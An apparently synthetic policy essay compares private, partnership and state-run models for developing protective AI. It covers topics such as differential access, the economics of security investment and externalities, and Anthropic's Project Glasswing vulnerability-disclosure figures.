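# Public, private and partnership models for developing protective AI

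## What protective AI is and three ways of getting it built

Protective AI, which some writers call defensive AI, is artificial intelligence built or adapted mainly to prevent, detect or repair harm. It includes the fraud filters that banks have run for years and newer systems that find and fix flaws in a water utility's software. A company can develop such a system at its own expense, a government and a company can develop it together, or a government can set the rules and leave the development to others. These arrangements differ in cost, speed and who ends up protected.

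*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes a common design for protective AI. Developers train a model on known attack patterns and a large record of normal activity so that it can flag unusual activity and trigger a response. Banks use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them against phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords.

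The first is software repair. An AI system reads a program's code, looks for mistakes that could let an intruder in, tests whether they are real and drafts a patch, a change to the code that fixes them. Developers must then check that the patch does not conflict with the rest of the program, and the people who run the machines must check again before they install it, because a bad release can cause widespread disruption. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. They judge that the strongest AI models have so far sped up the discovery of flaws far more than the development of patches.

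DNA-order screening protects against a different kind of attack. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from companies that synthesise it, and an attacker could do the same. A screening model compares every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and, as Nouri describes it, halts production when it detects a toxin gene or an unusual combination.

Pathogen detection starts later, once people are falling ill. Health authorities can look for traces of a new disease in wastewater, or search public data for early signs of an outbreak, as the EPIWATCH system does.

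These uses interrupt harm at different stages. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then wider damage. Restrictions on development or release change what AI can do or who has it. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes the capability and its spread as given. It includes avoidance, which makes the dangerous use harder; defence, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. DNA-order screening is mostly avoidance, since it withholds a material the attacker needs, while software repair is defence. Pathogen detection is largely remedy, and its value depends on a health authority acting on the alarm.

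### Why the order of arrival matters

Much of the ability behind protective AI is dual-use, meaning that both attackers and defenders can use it. A model that finds flaws for a maintainer (the person, often a volunteer, who looks after a piece of open-source software) will find the same flaws for an attacker. In biology, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, AI could help someone design a deadly virus but could also improve the monitoring that would catch one. IFP argues that which of these abilities comes first could largely determine whether the new risk materialises. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a study of AI that speeds up AI research, likewise treats the key question as whether defenders can deploy dual-use abilities before harmful uses spread.

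Suppose an attacker and a defender receive the same flaw-finding model on the same morning. The attacker needs one usable flaw and can exploit it that afternoon. The defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and install it on every machine that runs the affected software. The defender therefore needs the model earlier than the attacker just to keep up.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the largest AI developers have a head start. A model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computation for training, how much computation each dollar buys, and how well the algorithms use it. The last two improve over time, so the same budget produces a better model each year. This has an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93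 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a performance effect, in which the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. The largest developers will therefore probably reach a dangerous capability first, and smaller ones will follow. In the meantime, the leaders can use their better models to find weaknesses before anyone with a weaker model exploits them.

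Whether a better model is enough varies by field. Pilz and his co-authors suspect that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even superior AI would not make up the difference, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study pointing the same way. IFP notes that vaccines and germicidal lighting take a long time to deploy compared with the speed of the worst pandemics, so it wants restrictions on some biological capabilities alongside faster defences. It is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where defenders can quickly put the capability that automates attacks to use in automated defence. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that this speed is doubtful for hospitals and utilities. Research on a defence can also advance the matching attack, so funders have to judge whether a project will leave defenders better off on balance before the outcome is known.

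### Four ideas for putting defence first

The most general of these ideas is differential technology development, which means influencing the relative timing of inventions to reduce a risk. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose delaying technologies that raise a risk, where that helps, and advancing those that lower it. Technologies that lower a risk include defensive technologies, which protect against another technology's harms; safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, which do the same job with less danger. Low-emission energy is their model case. When they announced the preprint, they credited the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

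The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find only that both are sometimes possible. In the 2022 working-paper version, they add that the approach may still help late in a harmful technology's spread. IFP objects that the original idea covers only the risks of new technology and leaves out what people lose when useful inventions are delayed.

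Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, built on the same idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, calls for faster technological progress, with a preference for tools that help people defend themselves without relying on large central authorities. A national pathogen alarm under secret government control would be defensive but still fall short of d/acc. Buterin also doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. He points to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to restore it.

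Critics in the AI safety community answered that very powerful AI may be only a few years off, in which case building good things faster would not be enough and governments would also have to slow the dangerous ones. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his essay. In response, he proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

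An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues for delaying the spread a little and using the time to prepare, rather than locking dangerous models away indefinitely. The best model costs more each year, but any fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, soon becomes cheap. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Much of the preparation need not involve AI, such as training infrastructure operators, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because preparation can begin earlier. She grants that the buffer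 may still be too short.

Current estimates put the buffer in months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the leading ones by about eight months, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones and cite a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. A buffer of this length is enough to get tools to people who already know how to use them, but not to produce a new workforce, because training skilled security staff can take years.

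Differential access is a way of giving defenders more of that time than attackers get. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped to coin the term in 2025, define it as shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain on attackers. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from their then employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options by risk. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, distribute medium-risk ones under control, and restrict the most dangerous ones to a few selected defenders. An AI company can put this into practice through an access programme, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted defenders a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public does not get. The drawbacks are that the public waits longer for useful models, outsiders find it harder to check the company's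 claims about them, and organisations without access fall further behind.

### From research to upkeep

It takes five steps to get from a new capability to a safer hospital, so access to a model does not by itself protect anyone. An arrangement that is good at one step may be poor at the next.

Research produces the capability. Developers have some choice here because they can train models on data about patching, sorting alerts or keeping an inventory of machines, as well as finding flaws.

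Someone then has to choose whom to help first, which Ee and Kraprayoon call triage. One option is to prioritise by reach, starting with cloud companies and security contractors, because an improvement to their products passes to thousands of customers. Another is to prioritise by consequence, starting with water, power and transport, where a failure does the most damage. These approaches can lead to different choices, and shared components complicate the decision further. Attackers recently slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software package that many AI systems rely on, which gave them a way to reach everyone who installed it.

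Translation turns the model into a usable tool. A water utility cannot experiment on its own pumps, so Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories supply digital twins (software replicas of the control systems) for testing. Operators would then report what fails in daily use and keep control of critical decisions until the tool proved reliable.

Distribution means getting the tool to the people who need it. The hardest to reach are under-resourced defenders, such as hospitals and utilities that lack security staff and money. Access alone achieves little for them, so Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments pay for engineers to work inside these organisations and fit the tools to their systems.

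Protective AI needs upkeep for as long as it is in use. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that Anthropic's Mythos, the model behind Glasswing, costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, a heavy burden for a defender with many systems to watch. Hospitals run around the clock and cannot stop for every patch, so they also need advice on which flaws matter and what else to do when patching is impossible. A DNA screen also needs a current database. The protective tool is itself a target because it sits deep inside the system it guards. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says the benefit depends on combining trusted access, rapid prioritisation and effective repair. If defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

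### Three models, four questions

The three models of development differ in who pays for these steps, who chooses the target (the harm to prevent and the people to protect), who controls access to the AI, and who delivers the work to users. The fully state-run project is at the far end of the scale.

| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the target | Who controls access | Who carries the work to the user |
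|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private initiative | Firms, foundations or industry groups | The funders and developers | The developer | Developers, security vendors, maintainers |
| Public-private partnership | Government and firms | Government and firms, by agreement | Usually the firm, on agreed terms | Firms, public agencies or both |
| Limited state involvement | Firms and their customers | Firms, within the state's rules | The firm, within the law | Firms and their customers |
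| Fully state-run project | Taxpayers | Government | Government | Public agencies |

Glasswing is a private initiative. Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme, was a partnership. A law that required DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but left them to buy or build the software, would be an example of limited state involvement. Nuclear technology is the standard example of the state-run extreme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States and of the related technical information. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) doubts that anyone could own frontier AI in the same way.

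Real projects do not always stay in one row. The American government paid for early research on the Internet and was a key first customer, but engineers were free to design it as they chose. In 1995 the National Science Foundation stopped funding its backbone network, and the infrastructure passed into private ownership. A single label would hide such changes, but we can see them by asking the four questions at each step.

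### How far past programmes count as evidence

Few AI defences have run long enough to show lasting results, so much of the argument relies on history. Vermeer examines nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance. He compares them on four features: whether the technology carried security or safety risks, whether it was dual-use, whether entering the field was expensive, and whether there were physical assets to control. Nuclear technology had all four. Encryption was risky and dual-use, but entry was cheap and there were no physical assets to control. The early Internet raised few safety fears. Genetic engineering in the 1970s was risky and involved controllable materials, but Vermeer does not class it as dual-use.

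None of these is a perfect match. Nuclear governance offers some lessons, he says, if dangerous AI stays expensive and depends on hardware that governments can monitor. If it becomes cheap and remains dangerous, genetic engineering is the better guide, and encryption shows what can go wrong. American export controls on strong encryption slowed its use at home and left behind weak standards that were still causing security holes decades later, while determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway.

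Vermeer studies how societies governed a technology. Judging a programme that set out to build a protection requires a different, four-part test.

- **Was the target clear?** Engineers can work towards a vaccine for a known virus more directly than towards "secure software".
- **Could success be measured?** Without an agreed measure, a funder cannot tell a working defence from a good demonstration.
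- **Was there a buyer?** A finished tool protects nobody if the organisations that need it cannot pay for it and nobody pays on their behalf.
- **Did an adversary adapt?** An opponent who studies the defence can undo a success that looked permanent.

The Human Genome Project does well on most of this test. It had a definite sequence to read, a clear end point and public money, but it faced no adversary that adapted to its work. It is therefore decent evidence about how to organise and fund research, but weak evidence about how to keep a defence working under attack. Software repair fits the test unevenly. A single flaw is a clear target, and developers can check whether a patch closes it, but the safety of a whole hospital network is much harder to measure. Large firms will pay for the work, but many volunteer maintainers and small utilities cannot afford it. Attackers also adapt, sometimes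 by studying a published patch to find the weakness in machines that have not installed it.

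## When firms have reason to build protection and when they do not

A firm will build a protective tool if it can collect more money from the tool than it spends building it. This calculation does not include the tool's value to everyone else. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Protection creates many externalities, because a repair that one company pays for often makes people outside the company safer too.

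Suppose a company could build an AI tool that finds and repairs a common weakness in the software of hospitals and utilities. The tool would cost $10 million to build and save 1,000 organisations $40,000 each, a net gain to society of $30 million. But the company could not collect anything close to the $40 million saved, because some organisations have no budget, some doubt that the tool works, and some expect to get the repair free in a later software update. If 350 of them pay $20,000 each, the company takes in $7 million and loses $3 million, so it does not build the tool.

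A subsidy of slightly more than $3 million would change the decision. So would a promise to buy the same value of licences for organisations that cannot pay, provided the company kept its other $7 million of sales. The two differ if the project might fail. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the company can expect only $5.6 million from its ordinary customers, so it needs a subsidy of $4.4 million before it starts. A purchase commitment would have to be $5.5 million, because the company collects it only if the tool works. The average cost to the funder is the same, but under the commitment the company bears the risk of failure.

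Individual computer users behave much like this company. Criminals can take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own machine are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it being used in such an attack on Amazon or Microsoft.

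### How much a firm spends on its own defence

Even when the whole loss falls on the firm, it makes sense to prevent only part of it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. After the firm spends z, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise

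[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and so stops at the point where one more dollar of spending prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of vL, the loss the firm would expect if it did nothing.

The bound comes from diminishing returns. In one of the families, each extra dollar removes the same small fraction a of the remaining risk, so S = v·e^(−az) and the best spending is ln(avL)/a. As a share of vL, the expected loss without protection, this is ln(k)/k, where k = avL, and it peaks at 1/e. The share is often lower in the other family, S = v/(αz + 1). For example, if L = $400,000, v = 1 and α = 0.00001, the firm spends $100,000 to halve its risk and accepts the remaining $200,000 of expected loss.

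The model assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. The firm decides once, faces a single threat whose likelihood it cannot change, and already has basic security in place, so new spending brings no new fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb say they do not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. The model's 37 per cent limit on spending does not always hold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case in which the best level of spending reaches 50 per cent. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that the limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The same paper calls the original model one-sided because only the defender makes a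 choice.

For protective AI, the more important limitation is that L covers only the firm's own loss. Suppose the breach that costs a hospital company $400,000 also costs its patients $1.6 million. The formula gives a budget of $100,000 based on the company's loss alone, and about $347,000 when the patients' losses are included. A manager who applies it correctly on the company's behalf will therefore spend less than a third of the larger amount.

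Gordon and Loeb also find that a firm may be right to neglect its weakest systems. In the family where the risk is v·e^(−az), the coefficient a shrinks as the vulnerability v approaches 1, because a system with very many openings is expensive to secure. With a potential loss L of $400,000 and their example value for the productivity of spending, only systems with v between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 are worth protecting. An AI tool that doubled the effect of each dollar would widen that range to about 0.04 to 0.87. Cheap protective AI could therefore make some old and badly exposed systems worth protecting, even if firms' motives did not change.

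### When one firm's safety depends on another's

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, asked what happens when one firm's carelessness can harm another. Their main example is an airline that screens its own bags but loads unscreened ones from other carriers. The same reasoning applies to companies with connected computer networks.

Each company can pay c for protection. Without it, the company suffers a direct breach with probability p and loses L. Protection removes this direct risk, but an unprotected neighbour can still pass on an infection with probability q. A company can lose L only once, however many breaches it suffers. The table gives one company's expected cost in each situation, using Kunreuther and Heal's figures of p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. We can read L and c as thousands of dollars.

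| | The other company invests | The other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| This company invests | c = 185 | c + qL = 285 |
| This company does not | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If the other company has invested, investing is cheaper whenever c < pL. Here 185 is less than 200, so the company invests. If the other has not invested, the comparison is between c + qL and pL + (1 − p)qL. Subtracting qL from both sides leaves c < pL − pqL, or

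c < pL(1 − q).

The right-hand side is now 180, so the company does not invest. Protection is worth less to it now because the neighbour's infection would sometimes have caused the loss anyway.

Both companies can therefore end up investing, at a cost of 185 each, or not investing, at a cost of 280 each. If neither has invested, neither has a reason to go first. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 would solve this by making investment worthwhile for one company whatever the other does. The second would then invest without a subsidy, because investing would cost it 185 and not investing would cost it 200. The problem would be harder if protection cost between 200 and 280. Both companies would still be better off if both invested, but each would prefer that only the other did. Seeing the other invest, or being assured that it will, would not be enough, so they would need a binding agreement,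 a rule or a payment.

A company has less reason to protect itself in a larger network if nobody else has invested. Kunreuther and Heal assume that one unprotected computer can infect all the others, so the most the company will pay is pL(1 − q)^(n−1), where n is the number of computers. With the same figures, the amount falls from 180 for two computers to about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. This is an extreme case, because real networks have internal barriers that limit the spread. A campaign that gets most companies to secure their networks gives the rest more reason to do so. A campaign that gets most people vaccinated can have the opposite effect, because people gain less from a vaccine when more of those around them are immune.

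Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the argument to financial firms that use AI agents, which take actions as well as make predictions. If many firms run their agents on the same underlying model, a single attack can reach all of them. The attacker's potential gain may then grow with every firm that adopts the model, while the cost of the attack stays the same. Nagaraj and Lee find that firms linked by contagion invest too little in prevention when each decides for itself. The shortfall is proportional to what they call systemic reach, roughly how far harm at one firm spreads to others. The paper focuses on prevention because monitoring cannot undo an irreversible loss.

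Nagaraj and Lee's paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it gives a reason to expect underinvestment but doesn't estimate how much. It also implies that if most banks bought their protective AI from the same developer, a weakness in that developer's model would expose them all at once. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model before a problem occurs.

### One strong team or every user

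How badly people underinvest also depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) drew the basic distinction in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, and Anderson and Moore illustrate it with a medieval city in *The Economics of Information Security*. If the city settles its wars by single combat, its safety depends on its best knight (best shot). In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of everyone's contributions (total effort). In a siege where each family guards one stretch of wall, it depends on the laziest family (weakest link).

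Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models these cases in computer systems. Two people each choose a level of effort, x₁ and x₂, bear its cost, and benefit if the system works. The chance that it works depends on the larger effort, max(x₁, x₂), in the best-shot case, the sum, x₁ + x₂, in the total-effort case, and the smaller effort, min(x₁, x₂), in the weakest-link case.

In the best-shot and total-effort cases, the person with the most to gain per dollar of cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. That person stops when further effort is no longer worth the cost to them. With ten identical users, further effort is worthwhile for the group until each user's gain from it falls to a tenth of its cost. Adding users widens the gap between the effort made and the effort that would be worthwhile for the group, because the total benefit rises while the effort stays the same.

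In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful user, so free riding is pointless. If all users are alike, they can reach the best level of protection without outside help, though they can also get stuck at a lower one. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that underprovision is less severe in the weakest-link case than in the best-shot case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* describes laboratory experiments that support this conclusion.

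Users are rarely alike, however. Varian shows that when users value protection equally but face different costs, the user with the highest cost sets the level for everyone, whereas the best level depends on the average cost. Each new user makes it more likely that the network includes someone for whom protection is very expensive.

Software repair combines these cases. Finding a flaw is close to best shot, because one strong team with a good model can find it for every user. Installing the repair is closer to weakest link, at least where one unpatched machine gives an intruder a way into the rest. Funders should therefore back a few very capable teams if they want more flaws found, and help the hospitals and utilities that find patching hardest if they want more repairs installed. This is also a reason to judge a programme such as Project Glasswing by its repair rates as well as the number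 of flaws it finds.

A single strong team may help less than expected. Anderson imagined a product with a million flaws, each very hard to find, and an attacker who needs only one. A defender who spent 10,000 times as many hours testing would still probably miss the flaw the attacker found, because different testers find different flaws. If that is right, finding flaws depends on total effort. But Anderson and Moore cite a study of the FreeBSD operating system in which separate searchers tended to find the same flaws, which would make a defender's head start much more valuable. How much a head start is worth will depend partly on whether AI systems searching separately also tend to find the same flaws.

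Varian also added an attacker to the model and compared the two sides by the ratio of what a unit of effort costs them to what they stand to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. An AI model that halves the cost of effort for both sides doesn't change which ratio is lower. To change the outcome, defenders need either a head start or a tool that helps them more than it helps attackers.

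### Buyers who cannot judge what they are buying

Customers often cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they do not know what protection is worth. Anderson explains the consequences with George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, and his later article with Moore gives a numerical example. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons remain and the price drops towards $1,000.

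A software company that spends heavily on security has the same problem as someone selling a good used car. Customers cannot see the extra quality and will not pay for it, so the company does better to spend the money on features they can see. The same could easily happen with protective AI, because a hospital that has gone a year without a breach cannot tell whether its new tool stopped attackers or nobody attacked.

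Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that the comparison requires a well-informed seller, and that companies selling security know as little as their customers. The post cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Anderson and Moore accept that vendors often do not know how secure their software is. The objection leaves the problem largely the same but changes the remedy. If sellers knew the truth, a warranty might be enough to reveal it, but if nobody knows, someone has to pay for testing. Who pays also matters, and Anderson points out that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluating laboratory.

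### The argument that markets undersupply defensive AI

IFP applies this reasoning to AI as a whole. Markets tend to undersupply public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid, and IFP expects many defensive uses of AI to be public goods. IFP grants that AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but in the worst case the risk to the public could far exceed that incentive. Nothing in computer science or economics guarantees that defence will improve as fast as attack. IFP therefore wants governments to choose and fund the neglected work.

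As evidence of neglect, IFP says that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up around 2 per cent of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure research on making AI safe, which only partly overlaps with building defences with AI, and because a small field may still be large enough. IFP also chose the projects in its collection partly because commercial incentives were unlikely to produce them, so the collection can't be used to estimate how much defence the market supplies. The theoretical argument is stronger, and it applies much better to some kinds of protection than to others.

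A bank that buys a fraud filter keeps most of the savings, so private incentives work well there. Incentives for software repair are mixed, because a company gains from fixing its own product but much less from fixing a free component that thousands of others also use. A DNA supplier that screens its orders bears the cost and may lose impatient customers, while nearly all the benefit goes to people with no connection to the company. Screening is also only as effective as the least careful supplier, because an attacker whom one supplier turns away can try another. Pathogen detection has the least commercial appeal, because an early warning protects a whole population and there is no obvious customer to charge.

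### The case that private incentives are enough

The reply to IFP starts from the fact that a firm can profit from building a tool without collecting the whole benefit. In the worked example, the company would build the tool if it collected $10 million of the $40 million benefit, even if the rest went to strangers. To show that markets fail, one has to show that the firm's share is less than the cost, not just that some of the benefit goes to others.

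A large platform owner may still capture enough of the benefit to justify building the tool. Suppose the company in the example also runs a cloud service that hosts 600 of the 1,000 organisations, which save $24 million between them. If the company can recover half of that through higher subscription fees and by keeping customers who would otherwise have left, it earns $12 million and builds the tool without help. The remaining 400 organisations may get the repair for free. The company might also avoid losses of its own, and it keeps all of that saving. A platform owner that can send automatic updates can also install a repair on millions of machines with one decision, which avoids much of the weakest-link problem.

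Varian's model supports part of this argument, since the party with the most at stake relative to its costs does the work and the rest benefit. For example, IFP reports that Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used free database program, that only attackers had known about and were close to exploiting. Defenders patched it first. Google had good commercial reasons to look for such flaws because SQLite is part of Android and Chrome, and everyone else who uses the program also benefited.

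Firms also protect their reputations and their paying customers, and they do it better when they bear the losses. Anderson compared banks in countries with different rules on disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while British, Norwegian and Dutch customers had to prove that the bank was. The American banks spent less on security than the European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well, though it took a liability rule to give them one.

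Firms do not always need a government to coordinate them. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not. A single insurer covering every firm could also reward each of them for protecting the others. Some security technologies have spread without coordination. According to Anderson and Moore, companies adopted SSH and IPsec, two methods of securing connections between computers, because each company benefited immediately on its own network. More secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems, which many organisations had to adopt together, were still proving hard to introduce when they wrote in 2006.

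A government subsidy may pay for a tool that a firm would have built anyway, or may back the wrong tool. IFP is enthusiastic about public investment, but its examples show how hard it is to choose what to fund. The chips that now train AI models came from the video game market, and the design behind most leading models came from Google's effort to improve search and sell more advertising. IFP also warns against funding some work too early. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be enormously expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable.

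Large companies defending products they already control have the strongest reason to build protection, while a company still trying to win its market has less. Anderson argues that where the first firm to attract a large following tends to win, it is rational for firms to ship early and fix security later, and that strict security can drive away the outside developers a new platform needs. AI companies competing for customers and developers face similar pressure.

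Even when private incentives produce the tool, they can leave out the people who most need it. Suppose the cloud company could adapt its product for small rural hospitals at a cost of $2 million. The hospitals would save $6 million but could pay only $1 million. The adaptation then has the same problem that the whole tool had at the start, even though the main product makes money. Very large harms are also a problem, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. It has no more financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that costs the public a hundred times that amount than to prevent its own bankruptcy. Concern for its reputation does not add much incentive if nobody can trace the harm to its model.

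### Selling both the capability and the remedy

A company that develops a powerful AI model can profit by selling protection against dangers the model creates. The original tool would bring in $7 million and cost $10 million. Suppose its maker now releases a general model that also helps attackers, doubling the losses the tool could prevent to $80,000 per organisation. If the maker still collects the same share, the tool brings in $14 million and becomes profitable. The tool's apparent benefit also doubles, to $80 million, but half of that only cancels a danger the company added, and organisations without the tool are worse off than they were at the start. Sales of protective AI are therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone has become.

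Anderson and Moore describe an older version of this conflict. Two firms, iDefense and Tipping Point, bought newly discovered software flaws from researchers and sent the details to the software's maker and their own subscribers at the same time, so that subscribers could protect themselves before anyone else. Such a firm could make its subscription more valuable by leaking flaws to harm nonsubscribers. Anderson and Moore do not accuse either firm of doing this.

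An AI company could face the same temptation without leaking anything. It could exaggerate a threat that only its own product can meet, or keep the best defensive version for its largest customers. It could also release a capability before defenders were ready because a rival was about to do so. But the developer is usually the first to know what its model can do, and a company that already sells to defenders can warn them quickly. Forbidding developers to sell defensive tools would lose that advantage. Outside testing of the threat and the remedy would deal with the exaggeration, and published terms of access would at least show who had to wait for the best version.

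Governments also have a conflict of interest. Anderson asks the reader to imagine running an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a serious flaw in Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for its own successful operations, but its superiors will probably never learn of successful foreign operations against Americans.

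## Defence programmes run by AI companies

An AI company can start a defence programme by deciding who may use its best model. It needs no new law or public money, and its staff already know what the model can do. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing. The company had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found and exploited software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It warned in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them. It therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to repair important software before the abilities spread.

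The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

In Glasswing, Anthropic controlled the model, chose the members and paid for much of the early use. The members and the maintainers of open-source software had to make the repairs. Flaws were found very quickly under this arrangement, and most arguments about the programme concern what happened after that.

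### How Anthropic chose the defenders

The eleven launch partners were four large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft), three makers of chips or network equipment (Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, reasoning that these organisations' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can reach. The drawback of choosing participants this way is that the earliest help went largely to companies that could already afford good security teams.

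In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in 15 countries according to CyberScoop. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), so the programme moved some way towards prioritising organisations where an attack would do the most harm. Every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, with good reason, because an intruder in a member's network might be able to use the model too, but a hospital with no security staff is the applicant most likely to fail them.

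Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security companies had a commercial reason to lobby, since Mythos might let them offer customers something their rivals could not. By choosing whom to protect first, Anthropic was also influencing which security companies would do well.

### How a suspected flaw becomes a repair

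Besides giving its partners access to Mythos, Anthropic uses its own models to search open-source software. Outsiders can follow this part of the programme most closely because the company publishes a count for each step.

A Claude model first reads a project's code and lists anything that looks like a security flaw. Anthropic calls each entry a candidate. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026.

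One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the firm judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 of them valid, or 94.2 per cent. These were only a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic puts the ones that look most serious first, so the rate for the rest could be much higher or lower.

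Anthropic next reports the flaw through coordinated disclosure: it tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after an agreed time. It had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. Outside reviewers had checked 1,862 of these reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without this review, in some cases because maintainers had asked to see everything, and it warns that they may include false alarms. Many valid findings were still unreported. Some concerned flaws that were already known or that the maintainer was unlikely to fix, and others were waiting because Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them.

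Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that they have not changed. Anthropic can therefore show what it knew and when, without helping attackers in the meantime.

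The maintainer then has to understand the flaw, write a repair and release it. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and released repairs for 629 flaws. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw, and the maintainer decides whether to issue a public advisory. Users are protected only when they install the new version, and Anthropic acknowledges that its count of repairs does not show how many have done so.

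### Why repairs fall behind

The public figures improved between May and November, but the backlog grew as well.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
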